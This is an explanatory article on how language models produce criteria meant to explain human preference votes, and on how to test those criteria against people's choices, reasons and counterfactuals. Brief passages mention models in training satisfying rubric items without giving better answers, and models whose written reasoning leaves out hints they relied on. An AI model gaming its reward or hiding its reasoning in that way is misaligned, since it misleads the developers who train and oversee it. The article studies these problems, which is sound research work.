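# Testing whether model-generated criteria match what people attend to when they judge AI responses

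## What a decomposition of preferences is and what it could match

Developers of AI chatbots rely heavily on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They train models on many thousands of these picks or use them to rank competing models. The data usually don't include the reasons for the picks. Some researchers now use language models to fill in those reasons, giving a model the two responses and the person's choice and having it list qualities that could explain the choice. Such a list can sound right without describing how anyone chose, and checking whether it does takes more than one kind of test.

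On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, one visitor asked for three concise statements that hold for both cars and computers. The winning response had three short bullet points saying that both rely on complex systems, need power, and extend our capabilities. The losing response had three longer numbered sentences about maintenance, upgrades, and storing and processing large amounts of data. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o 18,319 Arena pairs, told it which response the user had preferred in each, and had it list the likely reasons. For this pair, its explanation was that the "statements are brief and to the point".

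Brevity is a sensible guess, since the visitor had asked for concise statements and the winning ones are about half as long. Other explanations fit the vote equally well. The visitor may have rejected the losing response because it made a false statement, since an older car stores hardly any data, or may have found the bullets tidier than the numbers. The prompt asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic" reasons, which discouraged it from citing the false statement, though accuracy still came up in over a quarter of all pairs.

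Here, "brief and to the point" is a claim about the visitor. The response's brevity does little to establish it, since the response is also polite and grammatical. The claim could mean that she would have voted differently if the bullets had been longer, that she had brevity in mind as she voted, or only that the rule "pick the shorter one" correctly predicts her vote.

### Pairs, rubrics and scores

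A *preference pair* consists of two responses and a label marking the preferred one. An *annotator* is the person who supplies the label, such as a paid rater or an Arena visitor. A *criterion* is one stated quality, such as "gives concrete steps", and a *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring responses, with or without weights. Rubrics come from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require that an evaluator be able to check each criterion separately. Some rubrics grade broad dimensions like clarity, while others break quality down into yes-or-no checks.

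A *decomposition* is a set of criteria offered as an explanation of people's preferences. The same list can also be used as a rubric, and its wording will not show which use is intended. A decomposition can be false because it is a claim about people, whereas a rubric is an instruction, which can be useful or useless. Several lists may also reproduce the same choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for extracting written principles from preference pairs and describes the result as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data.

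Two kinds of model stand in for annotators. An *LLM judge* is a language model that compares or scores responses, with or without a rubric to follow. A *reward model* gives each response a single number, and developers use that number to train other models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual way to build one, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that A wins is

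P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

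The formula leaves open where the scores come from. A reward model computes them inside a neural network and gives no reasons. A decomposition with weights replaces the network with a sum that people can read:

r(A) = w₁c₁(A) + w₂c₂(A) + …

c₁(A) is how well response A meets the first criterion, and w₁ is that criterion's weight, or how much a change in c₁ changes the judgment. Without weights, a list of criteria may not explain even a single choice. If brevity favours one response and detail the other, the list "brevity and detail" is compatible with either vote. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which response A beats response B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under another, with the criteria unchanged. Even if a weighted sum predicts every vote, that does not imply that any voter decided by adding up weighted scores.

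### Looking, considering and being swayed

Saying that annotators "attend to" a quality can mean that they look at it, consider it, or let it change their choice. All three can happen together, but they don't have to.

The Arena visitor can look at part of a response without considering it, or consider it without it affecting her vote. For example, her eyes might pass over the winning response's opening line on the way to the bullets, and a second later she could not say whether the other response had such a line. Or she might stop at the claim about cars storing data and decide it is a stretch, but vote for the bullets because they are short, as she would have done if the claim had been correct.

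A cue can also sway someone who never considers it. Tidy formatting may make a response feel clearer to an annotator, who then sincerely reports that it was clearer. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic method to find features that distinguish paired responses in seven preference datasets. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, with length held constant. We can't tell from that figure whether voters thought about the formatting or whether it affected their votes.

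Some criteria concern what a response leaves out. An annotator may reject an answer because it contains no request for a missing number, but she can't have looked at that omission because it doesn't appear anywhere on the screen.

### Four things a list could match

The claim that the criteria match what people attend to is too vague to test. A list of criteria could match people's choices, the reasons they give, where they look, or what would change their choice, and each kind of match needs different evidence.

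| Possible match | What it would mean for "brief and to the point" | Tests that address it |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | A judge that favours brevity picks the same winners as voters do, on new pairs too | Reconstruction accuracy: the share of human choices that a judge reproduces from the criteria |
| The reasons people give | The voter herself names brevity | Written explanations and think-aloud protocols (records of what people say while they judge); more loosely, rubrics that people write |
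| Where people look | The voter's gaze dwells on the passages that make one response longer | Eye-tracking |
| What would change their choice | Longer bullets, with all else equal, would cost the response votes | Experiments that change one attribute at random; more weakly, weights estimated from existing choices |

Success on one row only partly carries over to the others. Longer responses tend to contain more detail, so a list headed by "thorough" could predict votes well in data where annotators were really favoring length. Movva and colleagues hold length constant for that reason, but they still caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices and may not cause them. They did find some overlap between these features and the reasons annotators gave. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the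 four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

Predicting choices has another weakness, because the judge that applies the list has its own preferences. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out that an LLM judge can agree with a human even when the rubric doesn't determine the winner. In that case, the judge has supplied the missing weights, and the agreement is wrongly credited to the list.

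### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's decision. An explanation can be one without the other. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

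Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. One alternative, erasure, is to delete the words that the explanation marks as most important and see whether the decision changes. Experimenters can also plant a cue and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies of that kind, in which language models often relied on hints that their written reasoning left out. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

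A list of reasons for human votes is in a weaker position because a model such as GPT-4o is explaining the decision of a person, whose internal workings nobody can inspect. An experimenter can run a model on a response with and without its last sentence, starting from the same state each time, but a person would remember the first version when reading the second. Experimenters can work around this by showing different versions to different people, or by spreading the changes over many pairs, but they then learn only an average. They may find that brevity wins votes among these people on these prompts, while the reason for one visitor's vote stays uncertain.

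The rule against human ratings also needs some adjustment. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. But here the list describes an annotator's own judgment, so her account of it counts for something, even though people have limited knowledge of their own reasons. A bystander can only guess at her reasons. Vodrahalli and colleagues told 50 online raters that most people preferred a given response, and the raters ticked the reasons they thought applied. They ticked GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. Because the raters had not cast the original votes and were guessing, much as GPT-4o had, the survey is good evidence that the reasons are plausible but almost no evidence that they are faithful. It does not support Vodrahalli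 and colleagues' inference that their 21 categories of preference cover more than 90% of real human preferences.

### How people judge and how responses ought to be judged

A list of criteria can accurately describe how people judge responses and still be a bad standard, because it may include their bad habits. A *descriptive* rubric states how people do judge responses, while a *normative* rubric states how people ought to judge them. Decompositions are descriptive by definition, but many of the rubrics that researchers compare them with are normative.

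*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,147 preference pairs with expert-written rubrics, defines a rubric normatively, as the essential conditions that a high-quality response must satisfy. The experts wrote each rubric from the instruction, without seeing the responses. One instruction reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so the experts' rubric rewards a response that points this out and asks for the rate. A model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead and favoured a response that assumed 3%. The model's rubric is wrong by the experts' standard, but a user in a hurry might well prefer the rough figure, and "gives a number" would then correctly describe how that user chose.

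The two kinds of rubric conflict most sharply over safety. *EvalTree* (2025) examined Arena comparisons in which an automatic filter flagged only one of the two responses as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic response in 50.89% of them, often because the other response was a refusal. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate on Arena, the largest effect they report there. Annotators of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset tended instead to penalize responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. An accurate description of Arena voters would therefore have to include "does not refuse". Few developers would adopt that criterion for harmful requests, and it would misdescribe the HH-RLHF annotators.

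A rubric therefore needs a test that suits its purpose. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, distinguishes rubrics derived from preferences from those derived from task descriptions. It requires the criteria in any rubric meant to explain preferences to apply to most of the prompts in question, fit their own dataset better than other datasets, and capture more than one underlying dimension. Twenty criteria that apply to only 3% of prompts fail as an explanation, however well they predict votes on those prompts. A normative rubric need not fit one group of voters better than another, and a mismatch with their votes may count in its favour.

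The distinction matters more in practice now that rubrics supply training rewards, a shift that Chen and colleagues place in 2025 and 2026. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a response earns credit for each criterion it meets, in proportion to the criterion's weight, and training pushes the model towards responses that earn more. Developers who use a descriptive rubric as a reward without editing it will teach a model whatever sways annotators, from bold headings to a dislike of refusals. If the rubric is merely plausible, they may train towards qualities that neither influenced the annotators nor meet any standard the developers chose. An accurate description can also help developers correct their data. Movva and colleagues found the preference against refusals, relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data and trained on the corrected set, which raised the model's score on a safety benchmark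 by 37% without reducing its general performance.

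## How language models produce criteria for human preferences

Language models produce criteria in three ways, which differ mainly in how much they draw on human judgments. A model can read response pairs labeled with human choices and suggest a reason for each choice. It can name differences between responses that a statistical method has already found, and researchers can then use the human choices to identify which differences are associated with being chosen. It can also write a rubric from the prompt without seeing any human choices. All three methods produce similar lists, so readers can't tell from the wording of a criterion such as "Gives concrete steps" how much evidence about people supports it.

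| Method | Input | Output | Claim about people that the output supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining labelled pairs (Findeis and colleagues) | Response pairs with the human choices | A short list of principles | A model that applies this principle sides with these annotators more often than against them |
| Naming features (Movva and colleagues) | Response pairs, with the human choices added only at the last step | Named features, each with an effect on the win rate | In this dataset, responses with more of this feature won more often (or less often) than others of the same length |
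| Writing from the prompt | A prompt, often with sample answers | A weighted checklist | None until someone tests it, because the checklist is a guess |

### Explaining labelled pairs

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model gives feedback on responses by following a written list of principles, the constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI goes the other way. Findeis and colleagues start from feedback that already exists and search for the constitution c that best reproduces it:

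maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over c, with |c| ≤ n.

p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, and n is the maximum number of principles. The formula's only information about the annotators is their choices. A list of principles that works for M may not work for another model.

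The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A model sees one pair and the human choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". By default it does this under two different prompts, each of which asks for several principles.
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard clustering method, k-means, then groups the principles whose numbers lie close together.
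3. **Subsample.** The algorithm picks one principle at random from each cluster and drops the others.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and reports whether it favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply. The algorithm compares these votes with the human choices.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm discards principles that do not help to reproduce the choices, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs (the default). It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

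Ranking by the net count favours broad principles. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, one principle applies to 600 and is right on 330 of them. Its net count is 60. Another applies to 100 pairs and is right on 75, so its net count is only 50, even though it is much more accurate where it applies.

Testing and filtering matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed these steps, performance dropped on every dataset they tried, and by more than when they removed any other step. This makes sense, because generation alone yields only guesses like the one GPT-4o made about the Arena visitor. They also ran the algorithm on labels that followed rules they had made up, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, and the constitutions often came close to those rules. So the method can find a simple rule where there is one. With human votes, nobody has the rules to compare against,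 so the software warns users with every constitution not to mistake it for the annotators' reasoning.

False principles can arise at several points, including when a model generates them. The model is told which response won and has to explain why, so it relies on its own ideas of what makes a response good. GPT-4o would have given a reason even if the Arena visitor had voted by tossing a coin. The labels do limit the influence of these ideas to some extent. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with human-judged answers, GPT-4o wrote principles that led a judge to make most of the reversed choices, against its usual preferences.

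Clustering can also discard the right principle. K-means groups principles by similarity of meaning, but principles with similar meanings don't always favor the same response. "Is shorter" and "is clearer" could easily land in one cluster. If annotators were reacting to length and the algorithm randomly keeps "is clearer", it never tests "is shorter", and "is clearer" may well pass because short responses are often clear. Findeis and colleagues found that the number of clusters should not be too small, since good principles may otherwise never be tested.

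Some principles pass by luck. In the main AlpacaEval experiment, the algorithm worked from 65 pairs, so a principle had to apply to at least seven of them. About 6% of principles that do no better than chance would get six or more of seven pairs right and look excellent. The risk grows with less data. For two individual Arena users, the algorithm wrote personal constitutions from only 9 and 12 votes, too few to set any aside for checking.

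### Later versions of the method

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many principles fitted only the pair they came from. One was an instruction to the judge to select the response "that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The later steps filter principles but don't rewrite them, so a random draw could pick this one to represent a whole cluster. They changed the generation prompt to ask for more general principles, and chose the principle nearest the cluster's centre instead of drawing one at random. In a second version, they grouped the preference pairs before generating any principles. They embedded both responses in each pair for content, style and sentiment, and clustered the pairs by the difference between the two responses. They then showed the model three similar pairs at once and asked it for a principle the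 pairs shared. These changes raised accuracy only slightly on ordinary human data.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) introduces the most recent revision, ICAI+, which adds rewriting. It tests each new principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and soon drops those that rarely apply. In most runs it also drops principles that are right on fewer than 55% of the pairs they apply to. If a principle is right on between 55% and 65%, the model receives examples of its successes and failures and writes a better version.

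Many of the rewritten principles have exceptions. One favours a response that "provides concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity". This is more sensible than "uses bullet points for clarity", which came from the original method, but it is also a bigger claim about the annotators, who would have to value specifics in general but not when the prompt asks for brevity. The exception may describe how they judged, or it may only cover the cases where the simpler principle failed.

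Clifford and colleagues also reran the original algorithm with a selection rule that allowed principles below the 10% minimum, and their results show how much luck can inflate a principle's accuracy on training pairs. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles applied to at most 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520. The median principle was right on 100% of the training pairs it applied to, but the median fell to about 60% on new pairs.

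The criteria also depend on which model writes them. Clifford and colleagues gave two models the same data from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which a varied group of people compared chatbots, often on contested subjects. DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about sympathy and character, such as "expresses understanding of the user's concern". GPT-4o-mini produced principles about handling the conversation and practical matters, such as "suggests regular maintenance for longevity". The two lists predicted new votes almost equally well. Both may be partly right, since people can have many reasons for hundreds of votes, but the votes cannot explain why the lists differ, because both models received the same ones.

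The same principle can be interpreted in different ways, even when its wording is fixed. When two models agreed that one of the original method's principles applied to a pair of responses, they picked the same response only 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer on repeated runs about 80% of the time. A person may interpret the principle differently from the models, so testing it with one model does not quite test what that person takes it to mean.

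### Finding features before naming them

Movva and colleagues separate the search for differences from the explanation of votes. They begin with an embedding of each response, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

The result captures how the two responses differ, but it is a long list of numbers that no one can read. The method therefore trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network re-expresses each list as a few active features, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for any given pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. If feature 7 stood for bold headings, a positive value would mean that response A had more of them, and zero would mean that the responses did not differ in this respect. Researchers who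 study the insides of language models often use tens of thousands of features, but here using more than 32 mostly produced near-duplicates. Each dataset gets its own autoencoder, which is trained without the human choices.

The features start as numbers without descriptions. To name one, Movva and colleagues take five pairs from the top 5% of its values and have GPT-5 describe what most clearly distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different examples until they have five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active. It marks each pair +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The *fidelity* of the description is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The candidate with the highest fidelity becomes the name, and the feature stays in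 the analysis only if the correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

Only then do the votes come in. For each named feature z_j, a logistic regression estimates

P(A wins) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ_Δ),

where ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient β_j shows how the odds of winning change with the feature when the difference in length stays the same. With β_j = 0.4, for instance, one standard deviation more of the feature multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which turns an even contest into a 60% chance.

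This order leaves the naming model less room to apply its own ideas of quality, because it only has to describe a difference, not explain why people preferred one response. That may be why the two methods find different things. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on several datasets. On Arena, Inverse Constitutional AI produced general virtues such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", and none of its principles mentioned the voters' preference for headings and lists or for unsafe answers. A model asked to explain why people chose a response may be less likely to suggest that they liked its formatting.

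The regressions have limits too. Each includes only one feature and response length, so a feature's coefficient can reflect the effect of another feature that often occurs with it. Movva and colleagues reduce this worry by putting the ten strongest features of a dataset into one joint regression, where most remain significant. The coefficients are also averages over annotators, so they can hide disagreement. In Community Alignment, a dataset of value-related conversations, writing in paragraphs rather than bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 percentage points, the largest drop in the data, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

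### When the name is wrong

A feature can predict votes reliably even if its name is misleading. The fidelity check rules out names unrelated to the feature, but it can pass names that fit only loosely. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues report high fidelity for most features and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a name. They also asked three outside researchers to rate 47 of the predictive features. The raters found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful, which is evidence that the names are plausible but not that they describe the features accurately.

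A criterion's name can accurately describe the responses but suggest the wrong reason for people's preferences. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a 34-point lower win rate. The annotators probably objected to irrelevant material rather than to environmentalism. Three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. The method makes this kind of error easier because it embeds the responses without the prompt, so the autoencoder has trouble separating welcome advice on sustainability from the unwanted kind. Adding the prompt, however, did not consistently improve predictions.

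*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the autoencoder inside a reward model. The model's score is a weighted sum of feature values, so the features are faithful to the score by construction. They describe annotators less directly, because they explain a model that has learned to imitate people's choices. The feature names are also uncertain. GPT-4o named one feature "calculations and programming" after reading passages that activate it. Of the three passages shown, two end with a boxed final answer and the third is about reusable code. The feature might represent technical subjects or mostly the habit of putting the answer in a box, and the difference would matter to a developer who raised its weight.

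### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. They write the process that produces a preference pair as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(A, B | prompt) × P(choice | A, B, prompt).

Someone writes a prompt, models produce two responses, and an annotator chooses one. *Measurable preferences* are the features that differ between the two responses, so they depend only on the prompt and the responses. *Expressed preferences* are the features that predict the annotator's choice, so they depend on that choice as well. If both responses to every prompt take a secular view, or both take a traditional one, it is impossible to tell from the choices which view the annotators prefer.

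The way developers collect responses can affect which criteria emerge. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all, and the features that emerged reflect those differences. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses under an instruction to express diverse values, and the features that emerged concern content, such as social justice or practical steps as opposed to advice about mindset. Someone comparing the two lists of criteria might attribute all the differences to the two groups of annotators, when part of them comes from the responses they had to choose from.

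This limit also applies to Inverse Constitutional AI, which learns only from the pairs it receives. If both responses in every pair are accurate, accuracy will not appear on the list, however much the annotators care about it. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so we can learn little from their results about how much people value a correct answer.

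Limited variation can also produce false criteria. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected had a win rate 14 points lower. Annotators may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. If the uncertain responses in the data were mostly unhelpful, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether annotators disliked the uncertainty or the unhelpfulness. "Does not express uncertainty" would then predict the votes well even if annotators didn't object to uncertainty itself. Telling the two apart would require responses that are both uncertain and useful.

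### Writing a rubric from the prompt

The third method needs no annotators. In the simplest version, a model turns each requirement in an instruction into a yes-or-no check. Chen and colleagues describe several generators that work this way, including one that repeatedly splits a question into a tree of yes-or-no criteria. For the Arena visitor's request, a model might write "gives exactly three statements" and "each statement holds for both cars and computers". These checks have some basis in what the visitor wants, because she asked for both things. They are weaker evidence about her vote, since both responses may meet them. A further item such as "gives an example for each statement" would reflect only the model's idea of a good answer.

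Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe this in Bayesian terms. A constitution is a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), which sets out what matters before any prompt arrives. A rubric for prompt x comes from the posterior, P(R | x). A posterior is normally a belief updated on evidence. Here the evidence is the prompt, which describes the task but contains no judgment of any response, so the model learns nothing new about how people choose, however well it adapts its criteria to the prompt.

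Working from the prompt alone also produces poor rubrics. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this problem "rubric drift", where the criteria become generic or require things that have little to do with real answers. To build a collection of about 110,000 rubrics, they showed the generating model a sample response as well as the prompt. They then merged criteria written by several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, because a single model's criteria have gaps and biases. Merging can remove the quirks of one model, but not a mistaken idea that all the models share. Finally, a model compared two of the best responses and added harder criteria to distinguish them. For example, "Is the code correct?" could become a question about unusual inputs and running time.

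Other generators learn from the contrast between strong and weak models. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect responses from one of each, have a model draft five rubrics, and score every criterion by its *strong–weak edge*:

edge = share of strong-model responses that pass − share of weak-model responses that pass.

A criterion's edge is the share of the stronger model's responses that meet it minus the share of the weaker model's. If 80% of the stronger model's responses meet a criterion and 50% of the weaker model's do, the edge is 0.3. The system keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge. To fill gaps, it adds criteria from the rejected drafts and checks that every requirement in the prompt has a criterion. It also has a model write deliberately bad responses, to see which flaws the rubric misses, and a response that meets every criterion, to see what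 that response still lacks. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive response could meet.

The edge stands in for a human judgment of quality, but the two can disagree. If people like short answers and the weaker model writes shorter ones, a criterion that rewards brevity may get a negative edge and be dropped. A criterion that rewards a habit peculiar to the stronger model would get a positive edge even if no reader cared about that habit. Tkachenko and colleagues want their rubrics to rank responses as experts' rubrics do, not to explain anyone's votes. A strong model may be a reasonable guide for that purpose, but it is a poor basis for a claim about what annotators attend to.

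*QUBRIC* (2026) uses a method that can turn models' habits into requirements. The rubric writer's prompt includes a better response from a teacher model and a worse one from the model in training. Whatever the better response does well and the worse one lacks becomes a critical item. Content that appears in both also becomes critical because it is considered "likely essential". But two models may both open with a definition or close with a warning because they learned similar habits, and the rubric would then require those features.

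The instructions given to the rubric writer can also introduce ideas of quality. *MatrixReward* (2026) prompts the model to write three to five criteria based on four ranked answers and suggests dimensions to consider, including correctness, completeness, clarity, safety and style. Although the prompt includes an instruction not to use all of them mechanically, listing these qualities makes them more likely to appear as criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the rubric writer research the subject first and derive the criteria from what it finds. This should help it identify facts that a medical or scientific answer needs to contain, but it adds no information about which of those facts would sway a reader.

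### Turning a checklist into a reward

Developers can use any of these lists to train a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model writes 7 to 20 items for each prompt and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The labels stand for weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall item takes a positive form, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns credit by passing it. An LLM judge marks each item c_j as 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of items passed:

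reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

Suppose a model wrote four rubric items for the request about cars and computers. The response should give three statements (Essential), each should be true of both machines (Essential), each should be short (Important), and together they should cover more than one aspect (Optional). The weights add up to 3.0. The response the visitor preferred passes every item and gets a reward of 1. The other fails on truth, because of its claim about storing data, and on brevity, so it gets 1.3 / 3.0, or about 0.43. The scores match the visitor's vote, but the difference comes mostly from accuracy, whereas GPT-4o attributed the vote to brevity.

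In a second version, the judge sees all the items with their labels and combines them into one rating of the response from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that this worked better overall, though the judge then sets the weight of each item itself.

During training, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm compares the 16 responses with one another, so an item changes the model's behaviour only if some responses pass it and others fail.

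Giving the rubric writer a reference answer raised the trained model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, from 32.0% to 35.9%. A reference answer supplies medical knowledge, so this gain is not evidence that the rubric came closer to how patients or annotators judge responses.

Developers can also start from human choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for training models that generate images and other media, produces five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair. A language model merges the rubrics from all pairs into one structured rubric, which the judge then uses to compare new outputs. This links the reward to people's choices, but it still has the weaknesses of explaining labelled pairs, including the chance that the merging step keeps the wrong version of a criterion.

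A model in training may find ways to satisfy rubric items without improving its answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this risk by having a model condense 20 to 30 narrow items into two to five broader dimensions before training starts. Shan and Shao compare the problem to overfitting, since the model adapts to one particular guess at the criteria, including its errors. Averaging the rewards from several rubrics would reduce the effect of any single rubric's errors, but it would not help with an error that the rubric writer makes every time.

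## Checking whether the criteria predict people's choices

The easiest way to test a list of criteria is to check how often a judge that follows it picks the same responses as people did. This rate is called reconstruction accuracy. A score of 68% is hard to interpret unless we also know how the judge would have scored without the list and the highest score any list could have achieved.

### Setting up the test

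Researchers first set aside some labelled pairs for testing and derive the criteria from the rest. All pairs from one prompt should go in the same set, because a criterion about hot sauce can predict choices on another pair about hot sauce without applying to other topics. If the claim is about people in general, each annotator's choices should also stay in one set. Otherwise the criteria may score well by capturing the habits of particular annotators. If the claim is about one person, the natural test is whether the criteria predict that person's later choices.

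A language model judge then reads each held-out pair along with the criteria, but not the human label, and picks a winner. Each pair needs more than one run, because judges can change their verdicts when the two responses swap places or even when the input is the same. On one dataset, *PReMISE* found that repeated judging corrected about 60% of a rubric's apparent errors, so it used the majority of five answers.

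The accuracy then needs at least four comparisons:

| Comparison | How it picks a winner | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | The same judge picks the response it considers better | Whether the criteria add anything to the judge's own preferences |
| Shuffled rubric | The judge follows criteria from another prompt, dataset or group | Whether the content of the criteria matters, or any list would do |
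| Length only | A rule always picks the longer response | Whether the criteria predict more than a word count does |
| Reward model | A neural network trained on the same choices scores both responses | How much predictable information the criteria miss |

Findeis and colleagues ran something close to the shuffled comparison on PRISM. They wrote constitutions for two groups of annotators, born in different regions, and then swapped them. GPT-4o predicted 77% of the first group's choices with that group's constitution, 50% with the other group's and 58% with none, so the content of the list clearly mattered. However, they tested the constitution on the same 30 pairs they had used to write it, and in all 30 the winning response came from one model, Mistral-7B. A constitution that described Mistral's concise style would have scored well even if the annotators had preferred those responses for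 other reasons.

### The noise ceiling

No list can reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy that any account could reach, and researchers can estimate it from how often two annotators agree. Suppose that each pair has a better-supported response, the one most people would choose, and that each annotator picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if they both pick it or both pick the other one, so their rate of agreement is

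a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If annotators agree 63% of the time, then p, the chance that an annotator picks the response most annotators prefer, is about 75%. Even criteria that always predicted the majority's preference would match only about three quarters of individual choices.

The formula assumes that annotators make errors independently. If two annotators see the responses in the same order and both lean towards the first, they will agree more often than they would without that bias, and the estimate of p will be too high. A shared preference for long answers doesn't count as an error here, because it helps determine which response most annotators favour. The ceiling therefore measures how predictable people's choices are, not how well they judge. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution in *JudgmentBench*, a set of lawyers' judgments of AI-written legal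 work, that raters who agree may have converged on surface cues only loosely related to quality.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the other 74%, two annotators would still agree 63% of the time, but the ceiling would also be 63%, since no account can predict a coin toss. If difficulty varies but the other assumptions hold, the ceiling is between the agreement rate and the formula's result, here between 63% and 75%.

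In practice, some comparisons are harder to judge than others. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median tie rate on Chatbot Arena was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, compared an automated judge with people. The two agreed about half the time when the judge's scores were less than two points apart, and 87% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

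A judge can exceed the rate at which human annotators agree, although some researchers treat that rate as the ceiling. In *ReFigBench*, the judge matched individual annotations more often than two annotators matched each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement between experts and calls this a practical upper bound. Its rubrics reached 65.68%, and it attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. That may be right, but the formula allows a ceiling as high as 83%, which would leave 17 points to explain instead of six.

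The ceiling also depends on whose agreement goes into the formula. The 63% figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF, and measures agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the data. These groups may not be equally consistent. If the researchers picked the better-supported response 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would need to pick it only 66% of the time to produce the same agreement, and that would be the ceiling for predicting the crowdworkers' labels.

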